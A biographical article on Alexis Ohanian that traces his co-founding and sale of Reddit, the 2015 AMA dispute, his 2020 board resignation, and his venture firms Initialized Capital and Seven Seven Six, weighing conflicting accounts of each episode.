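# Alexis Ohanian: from Reddit to the venture firm Seven Seven Six

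## Founding Reddit and selling it to Condé Nast, 2005 to 2009

Alexis Ohanian, born in 1983, is an American entrepreneur and investor. He started the website Reddit with his college friend Steve Huffman in 2005, and they sold it to the magazine publisher Condé Nast the next year. Ohanian later came back to help run it. He now heads Seven Seven Six, or 776, a venture capital firm, which raises money from outside investors and buys shares in young private companies.

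Reddit belonged to the first batch of companies in Y Combinator, an accelerator that the programmer and essayist Paul Graham and three others started in 2005. An accelerator gives very young companies a little money and a few months of advice in return for a small share of ownership. Y Combinator's money was a seed investment, the first or nearly the first outside money that a company takes. Reddit opened without subreddits, which are forums within the site, each on one subject and run by volunteer moderators.

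### From Virginia to Y Combinator

Ohanian grew up in Columbia, Maryland, and entered the University of Virginia in the autumn of 2001. According to UVA Magazine, he arrived thinking of becoming an immigration lawyer, while The National's *Newsmaker* says he wanted to go into medicine. He seems to have had both ambitions. Years later he told an audience at the university that the medical plan lasted "for a week", until a first-year chemistry course ended it, according to the University of Virginia's *Alexis Ohanian Investing in Startups*. On his first day he met Huffman, a computer science student who lived across the hall. Huffman had seen the name "Alexis" on the door and hoped the floor was mixed. They became friends over video games and later became roommates.

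Ohanian earned degrees in history and commerce and expected to go to law school. Drawing on a podcast interview, Fore (2025) reports in *Millionaire Alexis Ohanian walked out of the LSAT 20 minutes in* that Ohanian left the admission test, went to a Waffle House and decided to become an entrepreneur. He could take the risk because he had no student debt and thought a future employer would not hold two years at a failed company against him.

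Huffman had the idea for the business, a service called My Mobile Menu for ordering takeaway food by mobile phone. During a student trip to Singapore, Ohanian tried the idea out on a commerce professor, Mark White, who liked it. In their last spring break, the two friends took a train to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to hear Graham give a talk at Harvard, "How to Start a Startup". Huffman knew Graham's work through his writing on the programming language Lisp. Ohanian had barely heard of Graham, but he was the one who asked him out for a drink afterwards, by his own account in Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *Reddit ft. Steve Huffman*.

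In *The Reddits*, Graham (2024) recalls that they met for coffee, which he agreed to because they had come so far. He also considers the meeting more important than they do. He writes that these two and a few others in the audience impressed him so much that he decided to start something to fund them, and that a few days later he urged them to apply.

Y Combinator then turned them down. Smartphones did not yet exist, so the founders would have needed deals with phone carriers and fast-food chains before they could launch. Graham and his partners believed then that they were funding ideas rather than people, and this idea was bad. But they felt uneasy about the decision, and Graham called the next day, while Huffman and Ohanian were on the train home, to say that they would fund a different project. The two got off at the next station and took a train back north. Y Combinator then gave them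 about $12,000.

All three men agree that the idea for the new project came largely from Graham. He had noticed how many readers reached his site through a page on Delicious, a service for saving links, that listed the links people saved most. Delicious produced that list only as a by-product, and Graham wanted a site built for sharing links. Huffman says he combined this idea with Slashdot, a technology news site whose community he admired. According to Ohanian, Graham was asking what would replace the front page of *The New York Times*. In his 2013 book, Ohanian writes that Graham also supplied the slogan, telling them to build "the front page of the Web".

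Graham's and Ohanian's accounts differ on what came next. Graham credits Huffman with Reddit's personality ("curious, skeptical, ready to be amused") and mentions no separate contribution by Ohanian. Ohanian claims credit for the name, a play on "I read it on Reddit", and the mascot, an alien called Snoo. He told Ventresca (2025), in *Alexis Ohanian ignored Paul Graham’s warning that Reddit’s ‘terrible’ name would be ‘poison’*, that Graham disliked both and suggested "Octopop" instead. In his essay, Graham says only that the pair wanted to call the site Snoo, could not afford the web address, and settled on Reddit as a stopgap.

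### How early Reddit worked

Users submitted links, other users voted them up or down, and the software ranked the links on the front page by those votes. Editors chose the stories on Slashdot, and Graham thinks this one difference explains why Reddit's news was fresher. Users could do nothing else on the site until Reddit added comments in December 2005.

Huffman wrote the code in about 20 days. Graham, impatient, emailed to ask why the site was not out yet, and Huffman replied with a link to it. Graham posted the link on his popular website without telling Huffman, who found out when his error log began to fill rapidly. Reddit's official birthday is the day of that launch, 22 June 2005.

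Graham's readers gave Reddit its first audience, but there were too few of them to fill a page every day. Huffman and Ohanian therefore posted links under made-up names, because a newcomer who saw that one person had submitted everything would probably not return. In Big Think's *Faking (Then Making) It*, Ohanian called this "deception, frankly", but he did not feel too bad about it because the site had no comments in which he could praise his own posts. The founders also used the fake accounts to post the kind of article they wanted to read, which Huffman said "set the tone" for the real users who followed, according to The Daily Dot's *How Reddit’s cofounders built Reddit with an army of fake accounts*.

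The people involved give different dates for the first day the page filled without help. Ohanian says it came about a month after launch. Huffman told students in 2023 that it took about two months, according to McManamay (2023). Chris Slowe, a Harvard physics student who had known the pair since that summer, places it in November, nearly five months after launch. Unlike the others, he also mentions that he was the stranger whose constant posting, under the name KeyserSosa, delighted Huffman.

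Slowe told Cannon (2016), in *Employee #1*, that Huffman wrote the code while Ohanian was "doing everything else". Ohanian designed the mascot, dealt with the press and bloggers, and later approached buyers. Huffman said that he made Reddit and Ohanian made it cool. The night work fell to Huffman, who slept beside his laptop for months so he could fix the site when it crashed.

Ohanian and Huffman also disagreed about how to organize posts. As Reddit grew, political links crowded out the programming links that Huffman liked. Ohanian wanted tags, so that one post could carry several labels and reach more people. Huffman wanted separate communities, so he created one subreddit for programming and another for politics, then used new fake accounts to scold anyone who posted politics elsewhere. Ohanian now says that Huffman was right. In 2008 Reddit let users create their own subreddits, and the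 site's later growth depended on that decision.

### Who counts as a founder

Y Combinator's company page, *Reddit*, lists Huffman and Ohanian as the founders. The sale announcement from Wired Digital (2006), the Condé Nast unit that bought the company, also lists Slowe and Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who had helped write RSS, a standard for following websites.

Slowe's startup in the first batch failed, and Huffman and Ohanian moved into his two spare bedrooms. He joined Reddit about six months after it began and has been content ever since to call himself its first employee.

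Swartz had come through the same batch with his own startup, Infogami, which made tools for building websites. Some months after Reddit's launch, the two businesses merged into a new company. Swartz maintained that the partners had agreed to call themselves co-founders, and Ohanian said in a 2007 interview that "we made him a cofounder". In July 2011 prosecutors charged Swartz with data theft, and *The New York Times* described him as a co-founder of Reddit. Ohanian objected in public for hours. The Daily Dot's *Debate rages over indicted ex-Reddit developer* recounts that he denied any such agreement and pointed to the sale's legal papers, which did not give Swartz the title. He also said that he regretted the 2007 remark and wanted Swartz to stop calling himself a co-founder.

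The dispute over whether Swartz was a founder is partly about definitions. Nobody disputes that Huffman and Ohanian built and launched the site without him. Graham, who had funded both startups, thought Swartz was still entitled to the title because the company behind Reddit came out of a merger. Ohanian's flat denial is harder to accept, because the 2006 announcement went out in the name of all four men, including him, and called them all founders.

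### The sale

Reddit attracted buyers early. Yahoo flew the founders out within months of the launch, and an executive there told them their traffic was a "rounding error" next to Yahoo's. They hung the phrase in their bathroom. Ohanian also looked for buyers himself. He sent a cold email to the press address of the online magazine *Slate* and worked his way up to a decision-maker at its owner, *The Washington Post*, which declined to buy Reddit because of the price, according to TNW's *The Washington Post almost bought Reddit in 2006* (2013).

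Condé Nast bought Reddit on 31 October 2006, when the site had more than a million visitors a month. *Wired*'s editor, Chris Anderson (2006), explained that day in *The next shoe drops* that Condé Nast was already using Reddit's technology on Lipstick.com, a trial site where readers ranked celebrity news, and that he thought this kind of voting would suit many narrow subjects. The announcement gave no price. It said the company would move from Boston to San Francisco, where its four founders would continue to run it as Wired Digital employees.

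Because the parties kept the terms private, later reports of the sale price range from $10 million to $20 million. RealClearMarkets' *Reddit* (2015) gives $20 million as a reported figure. Huffman and Ohanian, who took part in the sale, both say it was $10 million.

Ohanian's explanation for selling has changed more in emphasis than in substance. In 2011 he told the business blog Signal vs. Noise that with so much going on in his life he had felt "relieved more than anything else". In Reddit's first months his girlfriend had fallen several storeys and gone into a coma, and about two months later doctors found that his mother had terminal brain cancer. The offer was also more than his parents would earn in their working lives. In the 2024 podcast he added a business reason: early in 2006 Graham and his partner Jessica Livingston had advised him to sell because Reddit was releasing little new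 software, which they took as a sign of distress.

Huffman's memories support this. Ohanian was often with his mother, Slowe was in his laboratory all day and Swartz had stopped working on Reddit, so Huffman was keeping the site online mostly alone. He saw the offer as an escape, and he also thought selling was what founders did.

By 2025 Ohanian was calling himself "very naive". In an interview quoted in *Reddit cofounder once walked away with $10 million* (Fore, 2025), he recalled thinking it preposterous when Mark Zuckerberg refused a billion dollars from Yahoo for Facebook. When that article appeared in October 2025, Reddit's market value was nearly $40 billion. Two weeks later Ventresca put it at $38 billion, 3,800 times the sale price. The shares closed at $169.49 on 3 June 2026 (FinancialContent, *Reddit, Inc. (NYSE:RDDT) Stock Quote*, 2026), and in August the company joined the S&P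 500, an index of large American companies.

An independent Reddit would have had to sell much of itself to investors to grow, and it might not have survived 2007, so the founders did not necessarily give up $38 billion. Huffman's later holding is a better guide to what a founder might have kept. Fortune (2024) reported that he owned 3.3% of the company just before its 2024 stock market listing, after he had returned and run it for almost nine years. Even that stake made him a billionaire by late 2025.

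The promise that all four would stay lasted only until January 2007, when the company dismissed Swartz, who had complained online about office life within weeks of the sale. Ohanian and Huffman stayed for three years. Ohanian said he owed his new employers their money's worth, and he enjoyed the freedom they gave him. Slowe remembers the period less fondly. Reddit's audience kept growing, but the site still lost money. It could not raise venture capital because Condé Nast already owned it, the magazine business's advertisers did not want to appear on it, and every new user added to server costs.

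Signal vs. Noise dates Ohanian's departure to October 2009, though other accounts give 2010. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because he published a farewell on Reddit's company blog that October, exactly three years after the sale. The 2010 date may reflect when his next work began. That year he spent three months in Armenia as a fellow of Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans, and then helped Huffman launch Hipmunk, a travel search site, where he designed the brand and ran the marketing.

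## Returning to Reddit and resigning from its board, 2010 to 2020

In 2007, while still at Reddit, Ohanian launched a side business called Breadpig, a self-styled "uncorporation" that sold geeky merchandise and gave the proceeds to charity. He drew its mascot, a pig with wings made of bread. By 2012 he no longer ran Breadpig day to day. He later moved to an advisory role at Hipmunk, while Huffman and his co-founder Adam Goldstein ran the company.

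In these years he became better known as a campaigner. In 2011 Congress was considering two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let courts order search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Ohanian spoke to members of Congress, helped launch the national protests of 18 January 2012 and addressed a rally in New York. Wikipedia, Reddit and many other sites went dark for some or all of that day, and Congress soon shelved both bills. Nobody can isolate his share of the result because so many companies and groups took part, but *Forbes* called him "Mayor of the Internet". In October 2012 he and Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, travelled by bus from Denver to Danville, Kentucky, to campaign for an open internet during the election debates.

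In his book *Without Their Permission*, published in October 2013, Ohanian argues that the internet lets people build things without permission from those who used to decide what the public would see or buy. He had put this idea into practice in December 2012, when he helped the singer Lester Chambers raise more than $61,000 from the public for a new album. Reddit partly fits the argument, since its founders needed nobody's approval to launch it, though they did need Graham's money. Users could later create subreddits without permission too, and some created racist ones. Ohanian eventually broke with the company over how much racism it should allow on the site.

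### From adviser to executive chairman

Condé Nast turned Reddit into a separate company in 2011. Morris explained at the time, in *Reddit is (almost) free!*, that the publisher kept its ownership while Reddit's staff and a new chief executive took over daily operations. Reddit then had about 11 full-time employees and more than 20 million visitors. Ohanian, who had returned as an adviser earlier that year, joined the new board.

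The change let Reddit raise venture capital. Yishan Wong, who had led engineering work at PayPal and Facebook, became chief executive. In 2014 the investor Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, led a funding round that included Sequoia Capital.

Wong resigned in November 2014. Fortune (2014) reported on 13 November that he had left after a disagreement over new office space, and that Ellen Pao, the head of business development, would replace him temporarily. Ohanian would return full-time as executive chairman, a board chair who also helps manage the company. He took charge of marketing, strategy and communications, according to Robertson (2014).

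Those reports show that Ohanian returned before July 2015, the date some later accounts give. The confusion may come from coverage of Huffman's return that month. Netimperative's *Reddit CEO resigns after user backlash* (2015), for example, mentioned that Ohanian was back full-time at the San Francisco headquarters, though he had already been executive chairman for eight months.

Accounts also differ on when Ohanian stopped working at Reddit day to day. *Reddit cofounder resigns from board, urges black replacement* (Fortune, 2020) and *‘Not an easy decision.’ How Alexis Ohanian justified his departure* (Belanger, 2020) both give 2018, and the month usually given is February. Other accounts give 2016, which may confuse this with his departure from Y Combinator, where he had been a partner.

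### The revolt of July 2015

Reddit's best-known feature was the "Ask Me Anything" interview, or AMA, in which users questioned a guest. In May 2015 Ohanian announced a video division that would start by making films around these interviews. Victoria Taylor coordinated the AMAs from New York. She scheduled the guests, who had included Barack Obama, and often sat with them and typed their answers, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why you can’t read Reddit’s Ask Me Anything threads right now* (2015).

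Reddit dismissed Taylor on Thursday 2 July. This shocked the volunteers who moderated the AMA subreddit, and one guest flew to New York only to discover that the appointment was cancelled. The moderators closed the subreddit for 24 hours to work out how to manage without her. Business Insider reported that hundreds of other subreddits, many with millions of members, closed in solidarity. Their moderators were also angry that the company kept making changes that added to their unpaid work.

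Huffman later told Sequoia Capital's podcast that the shutdown left Reddit "truly offline", and Slowe remembered half of its communities closing. Coverage from that month describes a smaller protest, though one that shut many of the most popular subreddits.

Users blamed Pao. Business Insider's *Former Reddit CEO says Ellen Pao was framed* explains that many already disliked her because the company had closed several subreddits, including FatPeopleHate, whose members mocked fat people. She had also recently lost a much-publicised sex discrimination suit against the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. On 6 July, Fortune (2015) reported that she had apologised to users and said Ohanian would take charge of AMAs in Taylor's absence.

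The abuse continued, users petitioned for Pao's removal, and on 10 July she resigned. "I am just another human; I have a family, and I have feelings," she wrote in a farewell post quoted in Kokalitcheva's *Ellen Pao steps down as Reddit CEO* (2015). Pao said she did not feel able to deliver the growth the board wanted. She and Ohanian each described her exit as a mutual agreement about the company's goals, according to The Next Web's *Former Reddit CEO alleges co-founder Alexis Ohanian fired Victoria Taylor, not Pao* (2015). Huffman succeeded her.

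Two days later Wong published a different version of events. He wrote that Ohanian had wanted to change AMAs, disliked Taylor's role and fired her, and that Ohanian, as chairman, had more authority than Pao. Dan McComas, a former employee, disputed that last point, as Kokalitcheva (2015) reports in *Ex-Reddit CEO claims beloved employee was fired by co-founder*. Wong's harsher charge was that Ohanian should have said at once that the decision was his, but "he just sat back and let her take the heat", as quoted in The Verge's *Reddit is telling conflicting stories about the future of AMAs*.

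Ohanian replied that the AMA changes had come from him but he still reported to Pao. In another comment he wrote that changing how Reddit handled AMAs was "my decision" and that the botched transition was "my failure". A company spokeswoman told The Verge that he was not taking control of AMAs and had got involved only to help clean up after Reddit announced the transition badly. Her account is hard to reconcile with his comments.

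Ohanian's own admission is the better evidence because it was against his interest. It does not establish who ordered the dismissal, however, because he took responsibility for the new policy but did not clearly take responsibility for firing Taylor. He may also be right that he reported to Pao as an executive, but that settles little because he also chaired the board she answered to. It also does not answer Wong's complaint about his silence. Ohanian had mentioned his involvement before Wong's post, but for eight days Pao took most of the abuse for a change he had started.

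Pao made a similar complaint in 2017, criticising Ohanian for going to the Wimbledon tennis tournament in the days after Taylor's dismissal and so avoiding the fallout. Reddit's chief engineer, Bethanye Blount, who resigned within days of Pao, thought the company had pushed Pao off a "glass cliff", a term for giving a woman the top job when she is likely to fail.

### The argument over what to ban

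The two founders disagree on how Huffman came to return. Ohanian said at the time that he had pushed for it, while Huffman credits Altman, then a board member, according to Fortune. Huffman left Hipmunk during an attempt to sell it, breaking a promise to Goldstein.

Huffman decided that Reddit needed its first content policy. Until then, he says, the company had basically not removed things, although it had closed FatPeopleHate under Pao. Employees told him that they hated some of the subreddits but feared that banning them would break the site. Days after taking over, he wrote that neither he nor Ohanian had created Reddit to be "a bastion of free speech". Fortune (2015) reported that users quickly found a 2012 interview in which Ohanian had called it that.

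Whatever Ohanian meant in 2012, he later wanted tighter limits on what Reddit allowed. He compares the site to an endless Javits Center, a convention hall in New York. He thinks hosting racists next door to Pokémon fans implies some approval of both groups, and he would not host the racists.

Ohanian told *The Sunday Times* in 2025 that he had taken this argument to the board and lost. He said he had urged Huffman and the other directors to ban several racist subreddits and WatchPeopleDie, a collection of videos of people dying. According to Ohanian, they refused on free speech grounds, and one argument was that the videos helped people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Reddit restricted access to WatchPeopleDie in 2018 and removed it in 2019, after videos of the Christchurch massacre in New Zealand appeared there. Ohanian told Inc. that he had also argued to fellow directors that such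 bans would be good for business, again without success.

These are one participant's memories, told years later. Slowe, now Reddit's chief technology officer, remembers the company working through a list of toxic subreddits. By about 2018, he says, users had begun to respond to each ban by asking why it had taken so long. If both men are right, the directors were arguing over how much to ban and how fast, and no longer over whether Reddit should ban anything.

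### The resignation of 5 June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. After Reddit published a statement about the Black Lives Matter movement, Pao replied on Twitter that the company "nurtures and monetizes white supremacy" and should have closed The_Donald, a subreddit for Donald Trump's supporters. In a letter that week Huffman wrote that Reddit was looking for ways to curb hate, but he announced no immediate action, according to Axios' *Reddit co-founder resigns, urges board to give black candidate his seat*.

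On 3 June the moderators of several popular subreddits closed them or blocked new posts to protest against the company's rules on hate speech. Some of them criticised Huffman by name, as The Verge's *Alexis Ohanian asks to be replaced by a black candidate* recounts. Republican lawmakers, who had the opposite complaint, threatened on 4 June to act against Reddit for trying to censor The_Donald.

Ohanian announced the next day that he had resigned from the board, reportedly without telling Huffman first. He urged the directors to give his seat to a Black candidate. He pledged $1 million to Know Your Rights Camp, a non-profit founded by the American football player Colin Kaepernick, and promised to "use future gains on my Reddit stock to serve the black community", chiefly by curbing racial hate. Ohanian, who is married to the tennis player Serena Williams, said he was acting as a father who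 would have to answer when his Black daughter asked what he had done. He gave up his post at Initialized Capital, his investment firm, in the same month.

Williams said the announcement had shocked everyone, including her, and interviewed him about it live on Instagram that weekend. He said his seat was one of five on the board. Directors hold the company's executives to account but do not run the company, he said, and each vote is a chance to stand up for customers and investors who are not in the room.

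Some critics thought the gesture came too late. Alexis Sobel Fitts of Jezebel, whom Belanger cites, pointed out that Ohanian had made his name and a good deal of money from a site that had long hosted racism. By resigning, he was also giving up the board vote whose value he was explaining. One explanation, from his later account of the boardroom, is that he could not win over the other directors on the issue that mattered most to him.

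### What the resignation changed

The clearest result was the appointment of a Black director. ITPro's *Alexis Ohanian steps down from Reddit board* notes that Huffman promised to honour the request. On 10 June, Reddit named Michael Seibel, who ran Y Combinator's accelerator programme and had co-founded Justin.tv, the company behind the streaming site Twitch. Thorbecke's *Reddit replaces Alexis Ohanian's board seat with black tech entrepreneur Michael Seibel* (2020) reports that he had known both founders since 2007. Huffman calls him a very close friend and says that Seibel advised him to return to Reddit in 2015. Reddit had filled the seat from its own circle rather than with an outside critic, though that does not mean Seibel would always side with Huffman.

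It is harder to credit Ohanian with the new rules. Later in June, Reddit adopted a policy against hate speech and closed hundreds of subreddits, including The_Donald. Turvill understood Ohanian to believe that going public had left Huffman no choice. A Reddit spokesperson told Turvill that the company had been working on the policy before Ohanian resigned and that his resignation did not prompt it.

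Huffman's letter, Pao's attack and the moderators' protest all came before Ohanian resigned, which supports Reddit's account of where the policy came from. But Huffman gave no date for any change in his letter, and he responded to the resignation by promising significant effort against hate speech. Ohanian may have helped speed up a change that was already under way, though there is little evidence that he did more.

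Ohanian now gives more weight to policy when he explains why he left. In the statements Fortune and Belanger reported in June 2020, he spoke about his daughter, racial hate and the need for diversity on boards, but did not openly attack Reddit's rules. In 2025 he told Turvill, "I could no longer feel proud about what I was building at Reddit". In January 2026 he told Reddit users that he had left "to pressure the company to make policy changes", according to Business Insider's *Alexis Ohanian was asked if he misses anything about leading Reddit*. He gave the policy explanation most plainly after Reddit had made the changes, although the explanations are compatible and a departing director might well keep boardroom quarrels private.

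The promise about his shares is difficult to value. Unlike the $1 million pledge, it came with no amount, deadline or named recipient. Belanger described it as a plan to donate the gains, but Ohanian's own word was "use", which could also cover investments. Selling shares became much easier when Reddit listed on the stock market in March 2024. Fortune reported that he still owned some from his time as executive chairman, but too few for Reddit to have to disclose his stake, so outsiders cannot calculate the gains. When Turvill asked how much leaving the board had cost him, Ohanian replied, "The price of a clear conscience is invaluable!" He put his net worth at about $350 million.

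Ohanian's friendship with Huffman, a groomsman at his 2017 wedding, was already strained before Ohanian resigned, and the two have barely spoken since. In his letter in the 2024 listing documents, Huffman discusses Reddit's founding without naming Ohanian. When a user asked in January 2026 whether he missed anything about leading the company, Ohanian answered, "I do not." At a *Wired* magazine event that autumn, he heard about a user who had covered up a Reddit tattoo with another design. He said he did not blame the man, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Reddit创始人：互联网越来越多为AI服务，而非人类* (2026).

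## Investing: Y Combinator, Initialized Capital and 776

Ohanian's share of the $10 million Reddit sale accounts for only a small part of the roughly $350 million he says he is worth. Much of the rest presumably comes from the Reddit shares he received later and from investing, which he began in 2010.

### How a venture firm makes money

A venture capital firm usually charges its investors a yearly fee, often about 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of any profit, often 20%. At those rates, a $100 million fund pays $20 million in fees over ten years, and the firm can invest the other $80 million by putting $4 million into each of 20 companies. If ten of them fail, nine return only what the fund paid, and one returns fifty times as much, the fund collects $236 million, $200 million of it from the one winner. The investors first recover their $100 million, then the firm takes a fifth of the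 remaining $136 million, about $27 million, and the investors keep the rest. Without the winner, the investors would have lost most of their money, but the firm would still have earned its $20 million in fees.

Firms usually advertise their assets under management, the total value they manage for their investors. This total can rise even when nobody has added money to the fund. If a new investor buys shares in one of the 20 companies at ten times the price the fund paid, the firm records the fund's $4 million stake at $40 million. Its assets under management rise by $36 million, although it has sold nothing and the company may still fail. The total usually also includes money that investors have promised but not yet handed over.

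### Y Combinator's man in New York

In June 2010 Ohanian set up Das Kapital Capital, a company for his advising, consulting and angel investing, in which a person puts their own money into young companies. Y Combinator also made him its "Ambassador to the East". He met applicants on the East Coast, advised the accelerator's founders in New York and represented it there. He later became a part-time partner, then a full-time one.

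The job suited Ohanian, who had always handled Reddit's outside relations, and it introduced him to many founders and investors. In 2014 the research firm CB Insights ranked him first among technology investors for "network centrality", which measures the number and quality of an investor's connections to other investors, but not whether their investments make money.

### Initialized Capital

Ohanian founded Initialized Capital with Garry Tan and Harj Taggar, who also worked at Y Combinator. Some accounts date the firm to 2010 and others to 2011. The partners notified regulators of their first fund in February 2012.

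That fund raised only $7 million, but Initialized specialised in seed investments, where a small sum can buy a meaningful share of a company. In 2013 it wired $200,000 to Brian Armstrong, the founder of Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency marketplace. It also invested early in the grocery delivery company Instacart. Both companies had been through Y Combinator, so the three partners were well placed to hear about them early.

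The funds soon grew. Initialized raised $39 million for its second fund in 2013. In 2016 it sought $100 million for its third and raised more, though reports differ on whether the total was $115 million or $125 million. The fourth fund, in 2018, was $225 million. Tan had left Y Combinator in 2015 to work on Initialized full-time, and Ohanian left the accelerator in 2016 to help launch the third fund, probably while still working at Reddit.

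UTA Speakers' *Alexis Ohanian*, a biography from the agency that books his talks, credits him with building Initialized "to $100B in market value". This can only be the combined value of the companies Initialized backed, in which it owned small stakes. The firm's own assets were about $3.2 billion in 2021. Some accounts describe that figure as money raised, but the firm's known funds up to then total about $1.3 billion. Initialized raised less than $400 million of that while Ohanian was there and $930 million after he left.

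Ohanian helped to build Initialized into a very successful seed investor, but the public record does not show that he picked its biggest winners. Initialized counts 27 companies that it backed at the seed stage and that later became worth $1 billion or more, but three founders and their colleagues chose them, and some may have reached that value after he left. FinSMEs, a news site on start-up funding, calls Ohanian one of Coinbase's early backers, but the same is true of the whole partnership. The Twenty Minute VC's *Alexis Ohanian On Why Now Was The Right Time*, a podcast episode from around the launch of his next firm, credits him with backing the health company Ro, the freight company Flexport, the membership site Patreon and the trainer marketplace Goat. *Forbes* named Tan individually to its Midas List of the best venture investors several years running.

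He stepped down as managing partner in June 2020, the month he resigned from Reddit's board. UTA Speakers says he left to start 776, and the timing fits. He filed papers for a new fund within three months, and The Information, a technology news site, had reported his plans a month before that, according to *Alexis Ohanian files for a new $150M fund* (2020). Initialized closed a $230 million fund without him that August. Tan stayed until 2022, when he returned to Y Combinator as chief executive.

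### The launch of 776

The firm's name refers to 776 BC, the traditional date of the first Olympic Games. In *Alexis Ohanian Has a Plan to Fix the Internet (and the World)*, a late 2025 profile for the business magazine *Inc.*, Blum suggests the name is also a nod to Serena Williams, a four-time Olympic champion, and to their daughter Olympia. The firm's first announced investment was in Dispo, a photo app, where it led a $4 million seed round. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most money, but others contribute too, so some accounts are wrong to treat the whole of such a round as Ohanian's investment.

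By the time 776 announced its first fund in June 2021, it had raised its target of $150 million and invested in 17 companies. Bloomberg's *Alexis Ohanian Raises $150 Million for New VC Fund* (2021) reported that half of the fund's investors were women and 15% were Black or Indigenous, both higher shares than at most venture firms. Ohanian said that founders "want to know who we're making money for". The percentages appear to be shares of investors rather than of dollars, so they do not show who stands to gain most if the fund does well.

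Ohanian describes 776 as a technology company that deploys venture capital. This description is based on Cerebro, software the firm built for itself. VCBeast's *Seven Seven Six*, an entry in a directory of venture firms, lists Cerebro's uses as helping the team handle more work, tracking and supporting portfolio companies, and dealing with fund investors. The software could well save a small staff a lot of time, but it does not change how the firm earns its money. 776 has published nothing that would separate Cerebro's effect on returns from the effect of the firm's investment choices.

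Most of the firm's deals are seed investments, and VCBeast puts the usual amount at $500,000 to $5 million. The firm has also joined later rounds, and in June 2021 it led a $50 million round in Simulate, which makes plant-based meat substitutes. *Why Alexis Ohanian gave a second chance and funding to plant-based meat* (Newcomb, 2021) describes the deal as a second chance for the company. Other holdings include Heirloom, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, the synthesizer maker Teenage Engineering, and Feastables, the chocolate company of the YouTube star MrBeast. Blum stresses that women and people from minorities run many of the companies, and Ohanian wants to show that backing them is good business. A spokesperson quoted by Blum says Ohanian has put at least $100 million of his own money into the funds. That is a large part of his fortune and an unusually large commitment for a fund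 manager, and it means outsiders supplied less of the money than the headline figures suggest.

### The bet on crypto

Ohanian had profited from Coinbase, and in 2021 he told Bloomberg that he personally owned some Bitcoin and "quite a bit" of Ethereum. In February 2022 his firm announced that it had raised more than $500 million for two new funds (Reuters, *Reddit co-founder Ohanian's venture capital firm raises $500 million*, 2022). According to FinSMEs, $300 million was for very young companies and $200 million was for Series A and B rounds, the larger rounds that follow the seed stage.

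Crypto companies then made up about 40% of the portfolio. They included Lolli, which gives shoppers rewards in Bitcoin, the tax service CoinTracker, and Axie Infinity, a video game built around digital assets. Ohanian told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected crypto to be "the majority of the portfolio by the end of this year", according to City AM's *Reddit co-founder launches $500m crypto VC fund*.

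The Information later described a number of 776's bets as "ill-timed", especially those on non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership for things such as pictures. Early in 2022, as crypto prices were falling, 776 invested in Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of cartoon apes. As the market continued to fall, Ohanian's firm led a $54 million round that September in Doodles, which sold pastel-coloured profile pictures (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022, *Doodles raises $54 million from Alexis Ohanian’s 776 to expand NFT offerings*).

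He also planned a fund solely for crypto. In 2022 The Information saw fundraising materials for the fund, Kryptós, which was to raise $177.6 million, launch in October and buy crypto tokens, the digital coins that many crypto start-ups issue alongside or instead of shares. The materials presented the long fall in prices as a chance to back strong founders "at a discount". Seven Seven Six suspended the fundraising before the end of the year, though the headline of Blockworks' report, *Seven Seven Six To Launch $177M Crypto Fund*, had made the plan sound settled.

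The argument for buying in a slump was reasonable, and a venture fund has about ten years to be proved right. But Ohanian had made his prediction about crypto before most of the slump, so low prices were partly a new argument for a bet he had already made. Investors were evidently not persuaded, or the firm lost confidence that they would be. The holdings Blum picked out in 2025 were in consumer goods, climate, AI and sport, and none was a crypto company. 776's losses on NFTs are unknown, since private firms do not have to publish the value of each holding.

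### What 776 has raised and earned

In 2023 The Information reported, again from the firm's own documents, that 776 planned to raise $776 million for two more funds, over 50% more than it had raised in 2022. Venture firms were struggling to raise money at the time. At the common rate of 2%, $776 million would bring the managers about $15.5 million a year in fees, whatever the funds earned.

The firm does not seem to have announced how much it raised. Two years later, Blum wrote only that it had reportedly been working on the two funds. The confirmed total is therefore still the $150 million from 2021 plus about $500 million from 2022.

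Assets under management give a rough check on whether 776 raised the full $776 million it planned. They stood at $750 million in February 2022, about $100 million more than the firm had raised by then. Adweek's *Alexis Ohanian*, a speaker biography from 2024, puts them at over $900 million, and a spokesperson told Blum they were $1.1 billion in late 2025. By 2026 Adweek had updated the biography to over $1.3 billion. If 776 had raised the full amount, its funds would have totaled more than $1.4 billion, and the first fund had also gained value. The firm would have needed large losses elsewhere or large payouts to investors to end up with only $1.3 billion, so it more likely raised less than it planned. The first fund's gains are still too small to explain the growth since 2022, so the firm must have raised some new money, seen its other holdings rise, or both.

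Only the first fund has a published result, so there is no comparable figure for the 2022 funds, which invested during the crypto slump. A source familiar with the first fund told Blum that its multiple on invested capital was 1.9, which Blum explains as $1.90 returned for every dollar invested. But the measure normally includes the latest estimated value of shares the fund still owns, so investors may have received much less than that in cash. If the firm had invested all the money at the launch in 2021, a multiple of 1.9 by late 2025 would mean growth of about 15% a year, and somewhat more if it invested gradually. That is a respectable result, especially for a fund launched near the top of the market, but the figure comes from an anonymous source and may not account for fees.

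### AI companies and the Anthropic stake

The firm's recent AI investments have mostly been small. *Seven Seven Six Portfolio Companies*, a list on the recruitment site Employbl, includes Troveo AI, which supplies video for training AI models. Blum mentions Doji, an AI app for clothes shopping. In July 2025 the firm led a $6 million seed round in Ticket Wallet, which uses AI to list and resell event tickets.

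These choices match what Ohanian said that October, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *Alexis Ohanian on women's sports investing* (2025). He thought new companies were too late to compete in building the largest general models. A seed investor could still back suppliers to the big laboratories, such as Troveo, or consumer products good enough to beat those of established companies. The view is also convenient for a firm of this size, which could never have paid for the computing a new laboratory needs.

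Ohanian or his firm reportedly also has an early stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Neither his speaker biographies nor the reporting on 776's funds makes clear which of them owns it or gives its date or size, so it could be worth more than all the other stakes together or very little.

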